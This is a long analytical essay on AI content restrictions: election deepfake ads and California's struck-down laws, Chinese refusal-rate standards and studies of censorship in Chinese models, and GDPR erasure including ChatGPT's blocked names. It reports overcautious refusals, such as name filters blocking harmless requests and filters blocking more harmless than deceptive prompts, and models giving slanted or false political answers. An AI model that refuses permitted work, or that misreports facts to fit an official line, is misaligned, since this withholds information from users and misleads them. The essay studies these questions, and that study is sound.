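Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes its count of AI ads as an undercount. The researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals. Because they searched for disclaimers, they were more likely to find ads that had one, so the true share of ads without a disclaimer may be higher than 70%. In September, ads without one made up 69% of the total but 78% of the spending, so campaigns spent more, on average, on the ads they didn't label.

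The disclosure rate does not measure deception, because it counts ads that used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Leaving the label off those ads does not mislead anyone about a candidate. A labelled ad can still deceive people who overlook the small type. The Talarico ad is harder to classify because he had written the words but had never spoken them on camera.

A better measure of deception would sort AI content by its purpose. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* sorted 78 uses of AI in 2024 elections this way and found no deceptive intent in half of them, including parody and cases where candidates used AI openly. But the 78 came from a list compiled by the magazine WIRED, not from a random sample, and campaigns had many more realistic tools two years later.

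The figures also don't show whether the ads changed any votes. Javaid (2026) noted in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Talarico won his race despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates. Republicans lost many other races that year, so his margin might have been larger or smaller without the ads. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports some evidence that such ads can backfire on the candidate who runs them.

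### Kohls v. Bonta

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political humour as "Mr Reagan", published a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad. In it, an AI copy of her voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said that such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls sued the same day. The social networks X and Rumble and the satirical site The Babylon Bee also challenged the laws, and a federal judge, John Mendez, heard the cases together.

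| | AB 2655 | AB 2839 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to obey | Online platforms with at least a million users | Anyone who distributed the content |
| Main requirement | Remove or label deceptive election content | Don't spread deceptive content likely to harm a candidate or confidence in an election |
| Ruling | August 2025: struck down | August 2025: struck down |
| Ground | Section 230 | First Amendment |

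Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post, and it overrides conflicting state laws. Mendez concluded that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230 and that no part of the bill could survive, according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). California asked him to protect only X and Rumble, but later agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service. He therefore never decided whether it also violated the First Amendment.

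AB 2839 raised the free-speech question directly. The law covered audio and video that would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record. It exempted satire only if it carried a disclaimer. When Mendez first suspended the law in October 2024, he observed that a disclaimer of the required size would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video.

Mendez gave his full reasons in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. He first found that the law treated speech differently according to its subject and viewpoint. It could prohibit a fake video that made a candidate look corrupt, but not one that made the same candidate look heroic. American courts allow such a law only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, a test called strict scrutiny.

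California argued that AB 2839 resembled existing bans on defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment permits. Mendez disagreed because the law required only that harm be reasonably likely, not that it had happened. The law also let anyone who received a deepfake sue, including over a repost, whereas only the person harmed can sue for defamation.

He accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections. Its evidence included robocalls in January 2024 in which a fake Biden voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote. But he found that the state had less restrictive options. It could have banned false statements about when, where or how to vote, or let only candidates who had actually been harmed sue. It could also have relied on existing law and on corrections by other people. He also found the law unconstitutionally vague.

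California's expert had replied that deepfakes spread too fast for the government to correct them. Mendez was not persuaded, because the plaintiffs had shown that websites were already adding corrections written by users and by AI. Mendez seems right about videos that circulate for weeks, but a correction may come too late if someone releases a fake the night before the vote. A ban on lies about voting procedures would cover some of these last-minute fakes, but not a fake confession by a candidate.

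The ruling does not bind judges in other states. By June 2026, more than 30 states had laws on AI-generated media that applied to political ads, and most required disclaimers, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). There was still no such federal law.

Courts have also avoided the free-speech question by finding that a law doesn't affect whoever is suing, which can leave the law in force. In January 2025 a judge in Minnesota declined Kohls's request to suspend that state's criminal ban on election deepfakes, partly because Kohls labels his videos as parody and so was unlikely to face prosecution. Goldman (2025), in *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*, quotes another ruling that X's terms of service were not an agreement to spread deepfakes and that X did not endorse the intent of users who posted them.

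### What a company may refuse and a government may not ban

In 2024, Midjourney blocked pictures of two candidates, whether friendly or hostile and whether or not they could deceive anyone. If California had made this rule a law, it would almost certainly have failed in court, because it was far broader than AB 2839. Midjourney needed no evidence of harm and no exemption for satire, just as OpenAI didn't when it blocked King, because the First Amendment doesn't bind companies.

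There are good reasons to treat companies and governments differently. A satirist can switch generators, but a state can fine people for a joke whichever generator they use. Companies also have free-speech rights. In 2024 the US Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about what to include in its feed as the network's own expression. Courts have not settled whether this extends to an image generator's refusals, but a law that forced Midjourney to draw politicians would face a serious challenge.

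The distinction works less well when companies block speech to please a government. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. But if a company decides by itself that mocking the president is bad for business and blocks it, satirists have nobody to sue, even though the result is much the same as a state ban.

The law also gives companies a reason to refuse. Section 230 protects websites from liability for other people's content, but it may not protect a company whose own model draws the picture. Kohls's victory over AB 2655 is therefore more useful to X than to Midjourney. Private rights over likeness, such as those in the NO FAKES bill, could increase the legal risk of depicting politicians.

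### Should companies block politicians?

A block would make some fabrications harder to produce, especially for people who lack the skill to run their own model, so candidates would have less to rebut. An analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told PolitiFact (2026) that candidates will otherwise have to spend time answering false stories when they should be presenting their own message.

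Labels don't remove all the harm. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave people with negative feelings even when they know the video is fake. In the same article, Nathaniel Persily of Stanford argues that the bigger danger is dishonest people dismissing real recordings as fakes. A block might help with this too, since a politician caught on camera would find it harder to blame AI if convincing fakes were rare.

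But they would be rare only if nearly every generator refused. Campaigns that spend millions of dollars on ads can pay a specialist to use an open-weight model. Dishonest editors can also cut real footage or give it a false caption, as they did long before generative AI. The Wesleyan figures don't identify the tools used to make each ad, so they can't show whether any company's rule prevented one.

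People who wanted a quick joke are the most likely to give up. Satirists have long exaggerated politicians' faces and put ridiculous words in their mouths, and a generator lets someone who can't draw or act do the same. During the 2026 campaign for mayor of Los Angeles, fans of the candidate Spencer Pratt made widely shared videos of him and his opponents, often in scenes inspired by comic books. A block on depicting politicians would have stopped these videos as well as realistic fakes.

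A block can also favour people already in power. An image model has usually been trained on thousands of pictures of a president and few of a little-known challenger, so a list of famous names will protect the president first. The president also has more to fear from ridicule, because he has a record in office. Midjourney reduced this problem in 2024 by blocking both candidates, but its block on Xi gave him a protection that his critics abroad didn't have.

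Blocking pictures of politicians doesn't always benefit incumbents, since it also stops them from making fakes of their opponents. In Texas, Paxton was the state's attorney general, but it was Talarico who asked for limits on deepfakes. However, Talarico could answer a fake with his own ads and reach a large audience, while a satirist whose prompt fails has no comparable remedy. The case for blocking all pictures of politicians is therefore weak, even just before an election, when fakes and satire matter most. The case is much stronger for a narrow rule against fake officials who give voters the wrong date or tell them to stay at home.

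### Can a model recognise deception?

A rule against realistic pictures that deceive people may not spare satire, because whether a picture deceives depends partly on what happens after it leaves the generator. The exemptions in the NO FAKES bill also depend partly on what happens after that point.

In March 2023 Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, used Midjourney to make pictures of police arresting Trump. He posted them with a caption that made clear they were fake, but other people shared them without it. Afterwards, Midjourney restricted some pictures of arrests. The company could not have known from Higgins's prompt whether people would see the pictures with or without the caption.

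A generator can usually recognise a famous politician, estimate how realistic a picture looks and detect a scene that would be damaging if people believed it, such as an arrest. The company can ask users about their purpose, but a liar will say the picture is satire. Absurd content suggests parody, but Kohls's video combined absurd statements with a realistic voice, and viewers disagreed about whether it could fool anyone.

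Checking the truth of the words doesn't solve the problem either. The Republican committee's ad would have passed, because Talarico had written the posts, but it showed a performance that never happened. Most people would accept a historical drama built from a politician's letters, which does much the same thing. Riccio and colleagues point out that even people disagree about what counts as misleading, since cultures differ in how much exaggeration they tolerate.

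A filter could also block more harmless requests than deceptive ones. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 requests for images of politicians are meant to deceive, and that a filter catches 90% of these but wrongly blocks 10% of the rest. It would block 180 deceptive requests and 980 harmless ones, so about 84% of the blocked requests would be harmless. These rates are invented, but any filter with a modest error rate would produce a similar result if few requests were deceptive.

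A company can enforce a simpler rule based on appearance. Its model could draw politicians freely as cartoons and put a large, visible label on anything photorealistic. Users could still crop out the label, and a satirist might reasonably complain that it spoils the joke. But the model can apply the rule using the image alone, and the rule allows most political humour. The platform where a picture appears is better placed to judge deception because it has access to the caption, the account and people's responses.

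## China: the state defines what a model must refuse

Chinese companies block political content because the government requires it. They block much more than Midjourney, which blocked pictures of Xi Jinping because its founder wanted to avoid trouble. Before companies launch a chatbot or image generator that could influence public opinion in mainland China, they have to test how it handles a list of forbidden subjects and file the results with the authorities.

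### From the 2023 Measures to a pass mark

China's central government defines prohibited content in its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect that August. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, as well as obscenity and false information. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model (for instance by retraining it) and report the matter. Regulators can suspend a service whose provider refuses to make corrections.

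The Measures don't explain how to test a model. TC260, a national standards committee, did that in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A company could run the tests itself or hire an outside assessor. If it ran them itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance had to sign the report.

A revised version became a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and DeepSeek helped draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Both versions list the same 31 risks:

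| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Unauthorised use of a likeness, defamation, loss of privacy |
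| Failures in specialised services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information |

Each company compiles a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it weekly. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, so the company chooses how to distribute the remaining 7,500 or more. It also decides which names, dates and jokes to list under the categories the state has set.

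The company also writes three sets of test questions. The first has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. When testers sample 1,000 of these, at least 90% of the model's responses must be free of every listed risk. The second set has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, drawn from the first two groups of risks. The third has at least 500 questions that it should not refuse, about China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

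Testers draw at least 300 questions each from the second and third sets. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of the others. With 300 of each, a model that refuses 291 questions it should refuse (97%) and 24 of the others (8%) fails because it is too cautious. If the company retrains it to answer more questions about history and it then refuses 286 (95.3%) and 13 (4.3%), it passes.

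The 2024 document stated these marks as requirements, but the national standard puts them in an appendix labelled "for reference". It isn't clear how strictly regulators apply them, but regulators do check political answers. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, cite a Carnegie Endowment account of audits that focused on politically sensitive questions. They also describe a 2025 campaign after which the internet regulator reported that companies had become better at blocking such content.

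### The government's reasons

The stated aims of the Measures are the healthy development of generative AI, national security, the public interest and the protection of citizens' rights. They also commit the state to giving development and security equal emphasis. Research and internal use are exempt unless the service is offered to the public in mainland China.

Xi Jinping made a similar argument at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, encouraging open source but also calling for "security and controllability" (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). According to Webster, the government accepts that the two aims can conflict and insists on both.

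Many of the 31 risks would be familiar to a European regulator, including discrimination, defamation and misuse of a person's likeness. Defenders of the rules can also argue that a popular chatbot could spread a rumour or ethnic hatred to millions of people, and that a government is entitled to treat social stability as a public good. This is a reasonable argument for restricting incitement, but a much weaker one for restricting content that harms the nation's image, because accurate accounts of a massacre or a detention camp also harm that image, and the Measures make no exception for them.

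Users can complain to the company or to regulators when a service breaks the rules. A user could in principle complain about a needless refusal, since the standard requires companies to answer all questions that are not extreme or aimed at producing illegal content. But the Measures give users no way to challenge the categories themselves.

### Does the limit on refusals protect political speech?

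The Chinese standard limits how many lawful requests a company may refuse, including questions about politics. The EU's ban on nudifiers and the NO FAKES bill set no such limit. So a student who asks a Chinese model how the National People's Congress works should get an answer, even though a cautious company might prefer to block the subject.

The protection is weak, though. The company writes the questions, so it can put a difficult one among those the model should refuse, or leave it out. The 5% limit also applies to all subjects combined. The third set needs only 20 questions on each subject, which is 4% of 500, so a model could refuse every question about China's ethnic groups and still pass if it answered nearly everything else.

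The tests also push companies towards answers that repeat the official position. A model has to answer most questions about the political system, but its answers should not harm the national image, and repeating the official position is the safest way to meet both requirements. The 2024 document also told providers to guide their models towards "positive" content. The limit on refusals therefore probably gives users more answers, but not much more criticism of the government.

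The China Media Project (2026), a research group that studies Chinese media, connects such answers to an older policy of "information guidance", in which the state promotes the accounts it prefers and suppresses others. It argues that Alibaba's Qwen3 models tend to give positive information about anything related to China.

### What researchers have measured

Chinese image generators blocked political content before the Measures existed. In September 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that Baidu's ERNIE-ViLG rejected prompts that named political leaders or mentioned Tiananmen Square. Chinese internet companies already had to censor political content, and Baidu applied the same practice to images. Most later research covers models that write text or describe images, so it provides little evidence about what today's Chinese image generators will draw.

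Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese language models and five foreign ones. The questions came from events censored on Chinese social media, human rights reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The foreign models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

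Some of the Chinese models' answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models, though BaiChuan and ChatGLM did no worse than the foreign models.

Censored training data could explain part of the difference, because Chinese websites have omitted the same events for decades. To check this, Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. All the models they could compare refused less often in English, but language mattered less than the model's country of origin. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was also smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that general technical weakness isn't the main cause. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the Measures took effect, refused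 least, but it also came from an academic project, so its release date may not explain the difference. Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

Foreign models have this problem too. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Claude and GPT refused questions about political figures more often when the prompt was in Chinese. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

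Chinese models also vary. For *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights. The model answered "Yes" and listed the main areas of abuse. This is one answer from a test of hundreds of questions, but it shows that a Chinese company can release a model that criticises the government.

Counting refusals misses censorship that takes the form of a fluent answer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, using nine open-weight models that describe pictures, seven of them Chinese. They showed the models 200 pictures on subjects such as Tibet, Xinjiang and the Hong Kong protests, and also asked about some of the same subjects without a picture. Two language models judged whether each of the 21,708 responses, in Chinese and English, advanced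 the government's account. On a sample of 200, these judgments matched the majority view of three human experts about 89% of the time.

Prompts in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of an answer that favoured the government's account. If such answers made up 10% of the total in English, they would make up about 25% in Chinese. The Chinese models gave these answers 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as the foreign ones, depending on the judge. Such answers were most common, at 36.5%, when the researchers named a political subject and showed no picture.

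Across four generations of Qwen models, refusals fell while answers that favoured the official account rose. One would expect this from a standard that penalises refusals and also forbids critical answers. But the newer models were larger, and the last had a different design, so the study can't show that the standard caused the change. Whatever the cause, users are worse off in one respect, because a confident description of a protest as a riot gives them less reason to look elsewhere than a refusal does.

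### What stays in the weights

The standard requires companies to screen what users type, with keywords or classifiers, and to suspend people who repeatedly enter forbidden material. Like other filters, this screening isn't included when someone downloads a model's weights.

To pass the tests, a company has to change the model itself, not just filter its outputs. The 90% mark applies to model-generated content, which the State Administration for Market Regulation defines as what the model produces before any other processing. The company also has to filter the training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The TC260 version barred training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. All of these changes affect the weights, so they remain in place wherever the model is run.

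Tests of Qwen found signs of censorship in both the model and the service that runs it. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community, describes May 2025 measurements by SpeechMap, a public research project. The downloadable Qwen3 models widely censored criticism of China, most thoroughly in Chinese. The commercial version, Qwen-Max, also returned many error messages, which SpeechMap took as evidence of a further filter on Alibaba's service.

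Open-weight models don't always have strong refusals built into their weights. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored and gave them to QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. QwQ clearly refused only 13, but it may have given slanted answers to many of the rest, which a count of refusals would miss.

Other evidence suggests that much of Qwen's censorship suppresses information the model still has. In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI tested Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese on Pan and Xu's questions. Another language model classified its answers to 98 of the 113 sensitive questions as censored, and only 4 after Interpretic edited the weights. If the training data had lacked the information entirely, the edited model couldn't have given many substantive answers. But Interpretic warns that a substantive answer may still be wrong, and it hasn't published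 its method in detail. It also publishes the edited model, so it has an interest in the result, and anoni.net had found no independent replication by 1 November.

### Chinese models in American companies

Chinese political limits now reach people who never use a Chinese service. Alibaba said in August 2026 that people had downloaded its open-weight models more than 3 billion times in six months and built over 300,000 variants, according to Fortune (2026). The number of downloads isn't the number of users, because one company may download a model many times and another may serve millions of customers from a single copy.

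On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) warns that a company can download a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. It mostly covers economic dependence, copying of American models and cyberattacks, but it also warns that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

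The report's main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on US servers, and Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 daily exchanges with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

A model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square hardly matters when a customer asks a chatbot for a refund, but similar refusals could matter when a traveller asks about Taiwan's status or the history of Hong Kong. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Qwen doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. The risk is greater in a school tutor or a tool that summarises news, especially if users don't know which model it runs on. MPF's *Guided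 Intelligence*, published by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, warns that current EU rules could leave Europeans using such tools without knowing which model is behind them.

American companies can adjust the Chinese models they use. The Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't require Airbnb to preserve Qwen's refusals for guests in the United States. Airbnb runs the model itself, so it already avoids Alibaba's filters. It can also add instructions, connect the model to reliable sources or train it further.

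Some companies now specialise in such changes. Hirundo says that its edit of a Qwen coding model cut censored, biased or propagandistic answers from 46.6% to 4.0% on its own set of 500 questions. It also found that attackers could break into 70% of the apps the original model wrote for an American defence contractor and 59% of those it wrote for a Chinese one. The app figures come from one task, which Hirundo chose from 11 because it showed the clearest gap, and the company couldn't tell whether anyone had intended the difference.

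Retraining can remove a refusal more easily than it can supply facts that were never in the training data. It also fixes only problems that somebody has noticed. A company that tests only in English and only counts refusals could miss most of what Yang and colleagues found, so it should also test in Chinese and compare the answers with reliable accounts. The company could instead replace the model, though DoorDash estimated this would take six months for one model embedded in a larger system.

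*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs recommend an inventory of the AI components in each product and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. Even if the ban never passed, an inventory would help customers find out whose political limits a product might contain, but not what an American company had since changed. Hirundo calls its edited model "Westernized", and a business that adopts it accepts Hirundo's judgement about which answers on Taiwan or Tibet are biased.

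## Names and personal data: the right to erasure applied to a model

At the end of November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". When asked who David Mayer was, ChatGPT began an answer, deleted it and displayed an error message, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. The chat then ended and the user had to open a new one, as Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*. No government had banned the name, but people suspected that somebody had used the European law that lets individuals demand the deletion of their personal data.

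### Six blocked names

Five other names caused the same error: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists the likely reasons, most of them guesses.

Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had described him as a criminal in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. He and OpenAI settled out of court, according to Willison (2024). Turley, an American law professor, had complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment accusation against him. Scorza, then on the board of Italy's data protection authority, had explained on social media how people could use European law to get ChatGPT's data about them deleted. Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, had made no request and didn't know why his name was blocked, and nobody found a reason for Faber's.

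The name David Mayer might have referred to a theatre historian, who died in 2023 and had been confused on terrorist watch lists with a Chechen member of Islamic State. Many people suspected David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, but he denied asking for anything, according to ZME Science.

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and restored the name within days. The other names stayed blocked without explanation, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

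Willison noted that the block affected only the consumer app. Developers building products on OpenAI's models could still generate all six names, so the company had added a filter and left the information in the weights.

The filter reacted to a name anywhere in a prompt, as 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found for "David Mayer", so it affected many people who had never complained. A story archived by the AI Incident Database (2024) gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. If a journalist had pasted in an article about the bribery scandal, the chat would have ended as soon as ChatGPT reached the name of Hood, the whistleblower, so the filter blocked true statements about him as well as the false one. A student of Victorian theatre couldn't have got a reading list that included Mayer's books.

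The block was also easy to notice. A commenter in the forum thread *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* pointed out that when a company admits to hiding names but won't say why it hid a particular one, it invites everyone to guess why.

### Who can demand erasure, and when

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to the erasure of their personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The right belongs to living individuals of any nationality, not companies, although individual countries can make their own rules for the dead. An American company has to comply if it offers its service to people in the EU.

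A person can ask for erasure if at least one of these grounds applies:

- The company no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
- The person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal basis for using the data.
- The person objects, and the company has no overriding reason to continue.
- The company processed the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires the company to delete the data.
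- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

The grounds for erasure most relevant to a model are objection and unlawful processing, because developers collected most of their training data from the web without asking for consent. Developers usually rely instead on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that requires a company to weigh its own interests against those of the people whose data it uses.

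Article 17 also has exceptions that let a company keep data necessary for freedom of expression and information, a legal duty or public task, public health, or legal claims. Archives, researchers and statisticians can keep data if erasure would make their work impossible or seriously impair it. A newspaper can therefore usually keep an accurate report of a politician's conviction, and a state archive can keep the court file.

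The company normally has one month to respond and can take two more for complicated requests. If it refuses, it must give reasons and tell the person how to complain to a regulator or go to court. An organisation can also complain on a person's behalf. In a dispute about cookie banners, a Belgian regulator wanted to dismiss such a complaint as an abuse of the procedure, but the EDPB (2026), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, required the regulator to examine its merits.

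### Data about a person, not a concept

The right to erasure covers few of the concepts that people have wanted removed from generative models. A photograph of Donald Trump is personal data, so he could invoke Article 17 of the GDPR against a portrait, but his public role and the exception for expression would make his case weak. Greg Rutkowski could object to a false statement about his life, or perhaps to the use of his name as a prompt. He couldn't use the GDPR to remove dragons painted in his style, because a style is not information about him. Studio Ghibli is a company, Darth Vader is fictional and Martin Luther King is dead, so none of them has the right. No one can use it to erase a massacre, a religion or nudity either.

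Unlike rights over a person's likeness, such as those in the NO FAKES bill, the GDPR covers facts, opinions and falsehoods about a person as well as their face and voice. It can therefore protect an obscure person when a chatbot generates a false claim that they committed a crime.

### When a model holds personal data

A company can find a person's record in a database and delete it, but a model has no such record, so lawyers have debated whether its weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data. On that view, people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself.

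The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) took a different view that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which Ireland's authority had requested. The EDPB considers that information from the training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even though nobody can read it there directly. Some models clearly hold personal data, such as one trained on a person's recordings to imitate their voice. The opinion guides national regulators, who still have to assess each model separately.

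For other models, the EDPB set a test with two parts. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if both of these are insignificantly likely:

1. Somebody extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model.
2. Somebody obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

To decide whether a model is anonymous, a regulator has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get personal data out of it. The likelihood of obtaining that data must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average isn't enough. A model trained on pages about a hundred million people isn't anonymous if it readily outputs one woman's home address.

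A filter helps with only part of this test, because it can make a user's question less likely to produce the address but doesn't stop a person with direct access to the weights from extracting it. The EDPB tells regulators to consider such access, and notes that they may expect different levels of testing for a public model and one that only employees can use. It also warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks.

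Even if a model holds personal data, removing it is difficult. Retraining for each request would cost far too much, and editing David Mayer out of a language model's weights might affect other Davids, just as erasing Bill Clinton from an image model can damage pictures of other Bills.

False statements are even harder to erase. ChatGPT's story about Hood probably didn't come from any document that called him a criminal. The model combined his name with a real scandal, so a developer could search the entire training set and find nothing untrue to delete. The EDPB nevertheless counts inaccurate information that a model infers about someone as personal data.

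A regulator that finds a violation can order a company to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset. If that isn't possible, it can order the deletion of the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. An error in one person's birthday, for example, would hardly justify deleting a model that millions of people use. Regulators can take into account the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the violation, the amount of data, and the cost and feasibility of a remedy.

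### A birthday and a murder

In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024). heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could only block certain prompts. According to noyb, blocking those prompts would have blocked everything else about him too.

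The second case was much more serious. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT about himself, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons. The answer also included correct details, such as the name of his home town. In March 2025 noyb (2025) complained to Norway's regulator that OpenAI had violated the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. The group asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and adjust the model.

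ChatGPT had stopped repeating the murder story by then, according to heise online. noyb attributed this to the chatbot's new ability to search the internet. That helps Holmen as long as ChatGPT searches before it answers, but the model may still associate his name with the crime.

### Italy bans, fines and loses

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first and went furthest. On 30 March 2023 it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' personal data. It suspended the ban on 11 April in return for a list of changes, which included a way for people to have false information about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. Within weeks, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduced age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

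Benj Edwards, a reporter at Ars Technica, dates ChatGPT's name filter to the same month and links it to Hood's complaint, not to the Garante.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had begun training on personal data without first identifying a legal basis. If a court had upheld this finding, many people could have argued that OpenAI had processed their data unlawfully, which is one of the grounds for erasure.

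The court did not decide that question. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the entire decision because the Garante had no authority to make it. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante notified OpenAI of its accusations. The judge held that the Garante should have transferred the case then, including any violations that had already ended.

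Before the court published its reasons, Cross-Border Data Forum wrote that the ruling overturned the substance of the decision. The published judgment doesn't support this, because the judge left OpenAI's other objections undecided. But Cross-Border Data Forum was right that the Italian fine had been the only final GDPR decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch, although regulators in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also opened investigations. The temporary ban, which needed no lengthy proof, changed OpenAI's product more than the fine did.

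### Does a filter count as erasure?

Article 17 of the GDPR requires a company to erase data, not just to stop showing them. Keeping data while limiting their use is called "restriction", which Article 18 allows in certain situations, such as while a company checks a disputed fact. If a company has processed data unlawfully, the person, not the company, can choose restriction instead of erasure. On a strict reading, then, a filter on a model that still holds the data is not erasure.

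OpenAI and other developers can reply that people are harmed by what a chatbot tells others, not by model parameters that nobody can read. The EDPB gives this argument some support by listing output filters, and later training that removes or suppresses personal data, among the measures that can reduce harm to people and so help a company rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis. This doesn't settle whether a filter satisfies an individual's erasure request.

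A filter seems a fair substitute for erasure if the model is closed, the filter works in every product built on the model, and the company can show that it can't reasonably remove the data. The 2024 name filter failed this standard because it left the false story about Hood available to developers outside the app, and within the app it blocked everything about everyone called Brian Hood. No filter can meet the standard for an open-weight model. The GDPR also requires a company that erases data to tell everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but a developer rarely knows who has downloaded its model.

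EU law may soon explicitly let developers suppress one kind of personal data instead of removing it from a model. The European Commission has proposed changing the GDPR so that a developer that found special categories of data in a model, such as data on health, religion or sexual orientation, would have to remove them. If this required re-engineering the model, the developer could instead keep the data out of the outputs and away from third parties, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. National governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and kept a similar fallback for cases where deletion is technically impossible (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament doesn't expect to settle its position before February 2027.

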